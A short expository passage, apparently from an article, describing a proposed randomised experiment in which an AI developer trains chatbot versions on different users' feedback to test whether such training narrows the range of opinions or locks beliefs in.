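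Testing whole populations would require an AI developer's help. The developer could train one version of a chatbot on recent feedback from its users and another on feedback from people who had hardly used chatbots. It could then randomly assign users to the two versions and repeat the process over several updates. Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that the range of opinions would narrow faster among people using the version trained on its own users' feedback. The developer could then give both groups strong new evidence against a common belief. If the two groups changed their minds equally readily, the loop would have made opinions more alike without locking them in.
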